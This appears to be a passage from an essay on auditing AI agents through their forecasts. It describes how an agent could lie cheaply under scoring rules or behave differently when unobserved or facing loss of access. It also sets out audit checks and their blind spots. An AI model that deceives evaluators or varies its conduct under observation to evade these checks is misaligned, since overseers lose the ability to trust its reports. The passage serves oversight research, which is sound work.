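4. *The agent has no stake in what people do with its forecasts.* Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, notes that standard scoring rules assume a forecaster who cares only about the score. Suppose an evaluator asks before each of 1,000 steps whether the action will be authorized, and the agent lies once. A false forecast of 100% costs it a Brier penalty of 1 if someone finds out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the lie raises its average expected penalty by 0.0001. Boutilier designs payments that cancel the forecaster's stake, but this requires knowing what the forecaster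 wants, which is the very thing in doubt.

5. *The agent behaves the same way in use as in the test.* An agent might follow its rules except when nobody is watching, when a particular user asks, or when it is about to lose its access. An average over ordinary conditions can't rule out any of these.

The second premise seems the weakest to me for capable agents. A less capable agent might reveal bad aims through poor forecasts, but as agents become more capable, their accuracy on ordinary steps depends less on their aims.

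Intermediate scores can still catch misconduct, even if they can't rule it out. A log of forecasts contains thousands of specific claims that an auditor can compare with the agent's actions and its reports to the user. If the agent logged a 40% chance that a backup was complete and then told the user it was complete, the auditor can see the contradiction without knowing whether the backup worked. An evaluator can also ask the same question twice from the same saved state, with and without saying that a person will check the answer. If the forecasts consistently differ, the agent is responding to the prospect of a check, but matching forecasts may only mean that it treats both versions as a test.

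Auditors can also use forecasts to choose which steps to read. Suppose 10 of 10,000 steps are unauthorized and an auditor has time to read 100. Reading 100 steps at random finds 0.1 of the unauthorized ones on average. If 4 of the 10 are among the 100 steps where the agent's forecasts were most wrong, reading those steps finds 40 times as many. This works best for accidents and misunderstandings, since an agent may accurately forecast the results of a deliberate violation. An auditor should therefore spend part of the time on steps chosen at random and on steps where misconduct would do the most damage, regardless of the agent's forecasts.
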